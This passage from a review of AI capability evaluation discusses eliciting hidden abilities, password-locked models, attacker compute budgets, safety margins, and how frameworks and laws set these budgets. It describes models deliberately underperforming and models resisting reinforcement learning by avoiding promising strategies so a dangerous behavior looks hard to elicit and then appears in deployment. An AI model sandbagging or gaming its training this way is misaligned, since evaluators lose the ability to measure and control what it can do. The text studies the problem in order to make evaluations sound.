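Even with a good signal, the evaluator may have too few demonstrations, or the model may underperform too rarely to affect the average loss much. Clymer adds that some abilities may come from what a model learns during a long task, and that fine-tuning may be unable to bring these out directly. But he expects fine-tuning to remove simple forms of underperformance quickly, because "don't hold back" is a simple rule to learn, much like "don't refuse".

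Experiments with password-locked models test the third condition. Clymer shares the concern that these locks may not resemble natural underperformance, and adds that researchers can only check whether a model recovers skills they have already seen.

If a strong training effort fails to produce a behavior, the usual inference is that the behavior is probably hard to elicit. A model that resists training would break this inference in a more basic way, because the inference assumes that the model's outputs during training don't depend on what the training is meant to achieve. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only strategies that appear in the model's outputs, so a model that avoided every promising strategy could make the behavior seem arbitrarily hard to elicit. The same behavior might then appear in deployment without any elicitation. More training of the same kind wouldn't fix the estimate,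 but demonstrations from outside the model, or instructions to try a particular strategy, might overcome the resistance.

### Margins around a failed search

To claim that a model is safe from some attacker is to claim that eliciting the dangerous behavior takes a larger budget than the attacker has. This requires a lower bound on the budget needed, but successful elicitation experiments give upper bounds. Evaluators therefore have to argue from failed searches, and they have three main ways to strengthen the argument.

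The most direct approach is to search with a larger compute budget than the attacker has. Suppose attackers can use 100 GPU-hours, and methods could become ten times as efficient before the next evaluation. The red team should then use at least 1,000 GPU-hours with today's methods. OpenAI followed this reasoning when it used its own training methods on gpt-oss, assuming that few attackers would have better ones.

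Evaluators can also act before a model reaches the dangerous score. Davidson and colleagues recommend such a safety buffer and cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Under that policy, a model passed a task if it succeeded 10 percent of the time, and reached a threshold if it passed half of the tasks.

We can convert a margin in the score into a margin in the budget if we know how fast the score rises with the budget. If each doubling of the budget adds 3 points, a margin of 15 points covers an attacker with 2⁵ = 32 times the evaluator's resources. This conversion doesn't work for a behavior behind a password, because we can't predict a sudden jump from zero from any margin in the score. The evaluator then needs a method, such as fine-tuning, that can elicit the behavior without the password.

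METR's margins allow for future progress. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated six months ahead, using an aggressive trend in the length of tasks that models can complete. It judged that development over that period would pose low risk for the threats it considered if trends held, but it couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend. The assessment also relied on what OpenAI told METR about the model's training and elicitation, which outside evaluators often can't check.

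The remaining option is to repeat the tests. Clymer suggests treating deployment as a series of short periods, with new tests whenever scaffolds or training methods improve. The developer then has to bound only what attackers can do before the next test. This works only if the developer can restrict or withdraw the model when a later test goes badly. Nobody can recall published weights, so the first evaluation of an open model has to cover every later improvement by the whole research community. As Clymer says, a developer probably can't build a red team that stands in for that community.

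### Budgets in frameworks and law

Company safety frameworks can leave the size of these margins vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 25 percent for its description of how capability assessments account for later enhancements. The company had written only that "we incorporate this uncertainty into our assessments", without quantifying the uncertainty or any buffer. The framework received zero for the frequency of its evaluations because it didn't tie them to a specific increase in effective computing power. The paper adds that reasoning models need more attention here, since users can often improve their performance just by using more compute on each answer.

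OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss sets a more useful standard for open models: testing a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Judging what is feasible still requires an attacker budget, which Wallace and colleagues specify.

Lawmakers also have to choose budgets, often for other purposes. SB-1047, a vetoed California bill, would have applied the same rules to a covered model and to versions of it fine-tuned with less than a stated amount of compute. Wei and colleagues cite the bill as a reason to measure what an attacker can do within a fixed budget.

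Under the European Commission's guideline for modified models, someone who changes a model should take on the duties of its provider if the change uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier compute example, that threshold is over a million times the compute needed to fine-tune on 1,000 demonstrations. Most of the fine-tuning that Davidson and colleagues reviewed used under 1 percent of the original compute, which is also far below the threshold.

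A threshold that high would be a poor guide to whether a modification is dangerous, because someone could almost certainly remove a model's refusals while staying far below it. It may still be a sensible way to decide who has a provider's legal duties, since it exempts thousands of people who make small changes.
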